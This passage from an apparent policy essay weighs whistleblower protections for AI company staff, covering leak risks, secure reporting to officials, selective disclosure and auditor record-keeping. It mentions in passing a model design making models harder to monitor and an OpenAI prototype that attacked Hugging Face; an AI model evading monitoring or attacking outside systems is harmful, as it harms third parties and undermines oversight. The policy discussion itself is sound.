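The more people who can lawfully pass on a secret, the more ways it might reach a rival or a foreign government. AI companies have reason to worry, given the alleged bugging of OpenAI's conference room. A thief might also claim to be a whistleblower. The laws already guard against much of this, since neither covers giving secrets to a competitor and the federal bill protects only lawful acts. But officials need a secure way to receive reports, so that an engineer's description of an unreleased model doesn't end up in a public inbox, as OpenAI's warning to Services Australia did.

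A well-meant disclosure can also do harm. Whoever told The Information about Astra's design may have wanted to warn people that models were becoming harder to monitor. But rivals could have learned from the story that such designs make models more powerful, which would have encouraged the race that Pachocki and the fired researchers feared. This is a good reason to protect reports to officials more strongly than publication, and to protect disclosures about what a model can do more strongly than disclosures about how it works.

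Employees may also be mistaken, as some of Anthropic's staff were about Mythos Preview, or report only the most alarming facts. Companies are selective too when they announce results. An employee's account can be useful even if it is incomplete, because an official who hears it can ask the company for its test records.

Companies might respond to whistleblower protection by letting fewer employees see their strongest models, and this objection is harder to answer. Only a few people at OpenAI had used the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. With fewer people watching, a company is less likely to notice that something is wrong, and a law against retaliation cannot help an employee who never saw the model. But companies already restrict access to prevent theft, so it is unclear how much further whistleblower protection would push them.

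OpenAI also says that it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust". Disappearing messages make trust difficult because they remove evidence that could clear or incriminate an employee. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. One rule could require both to use a channel that keeps records. Staff would probably be reluctant to criticise their employer on a channel the company can read, so the auditor would have to hold the records and release them only if somebody alleged a leak.
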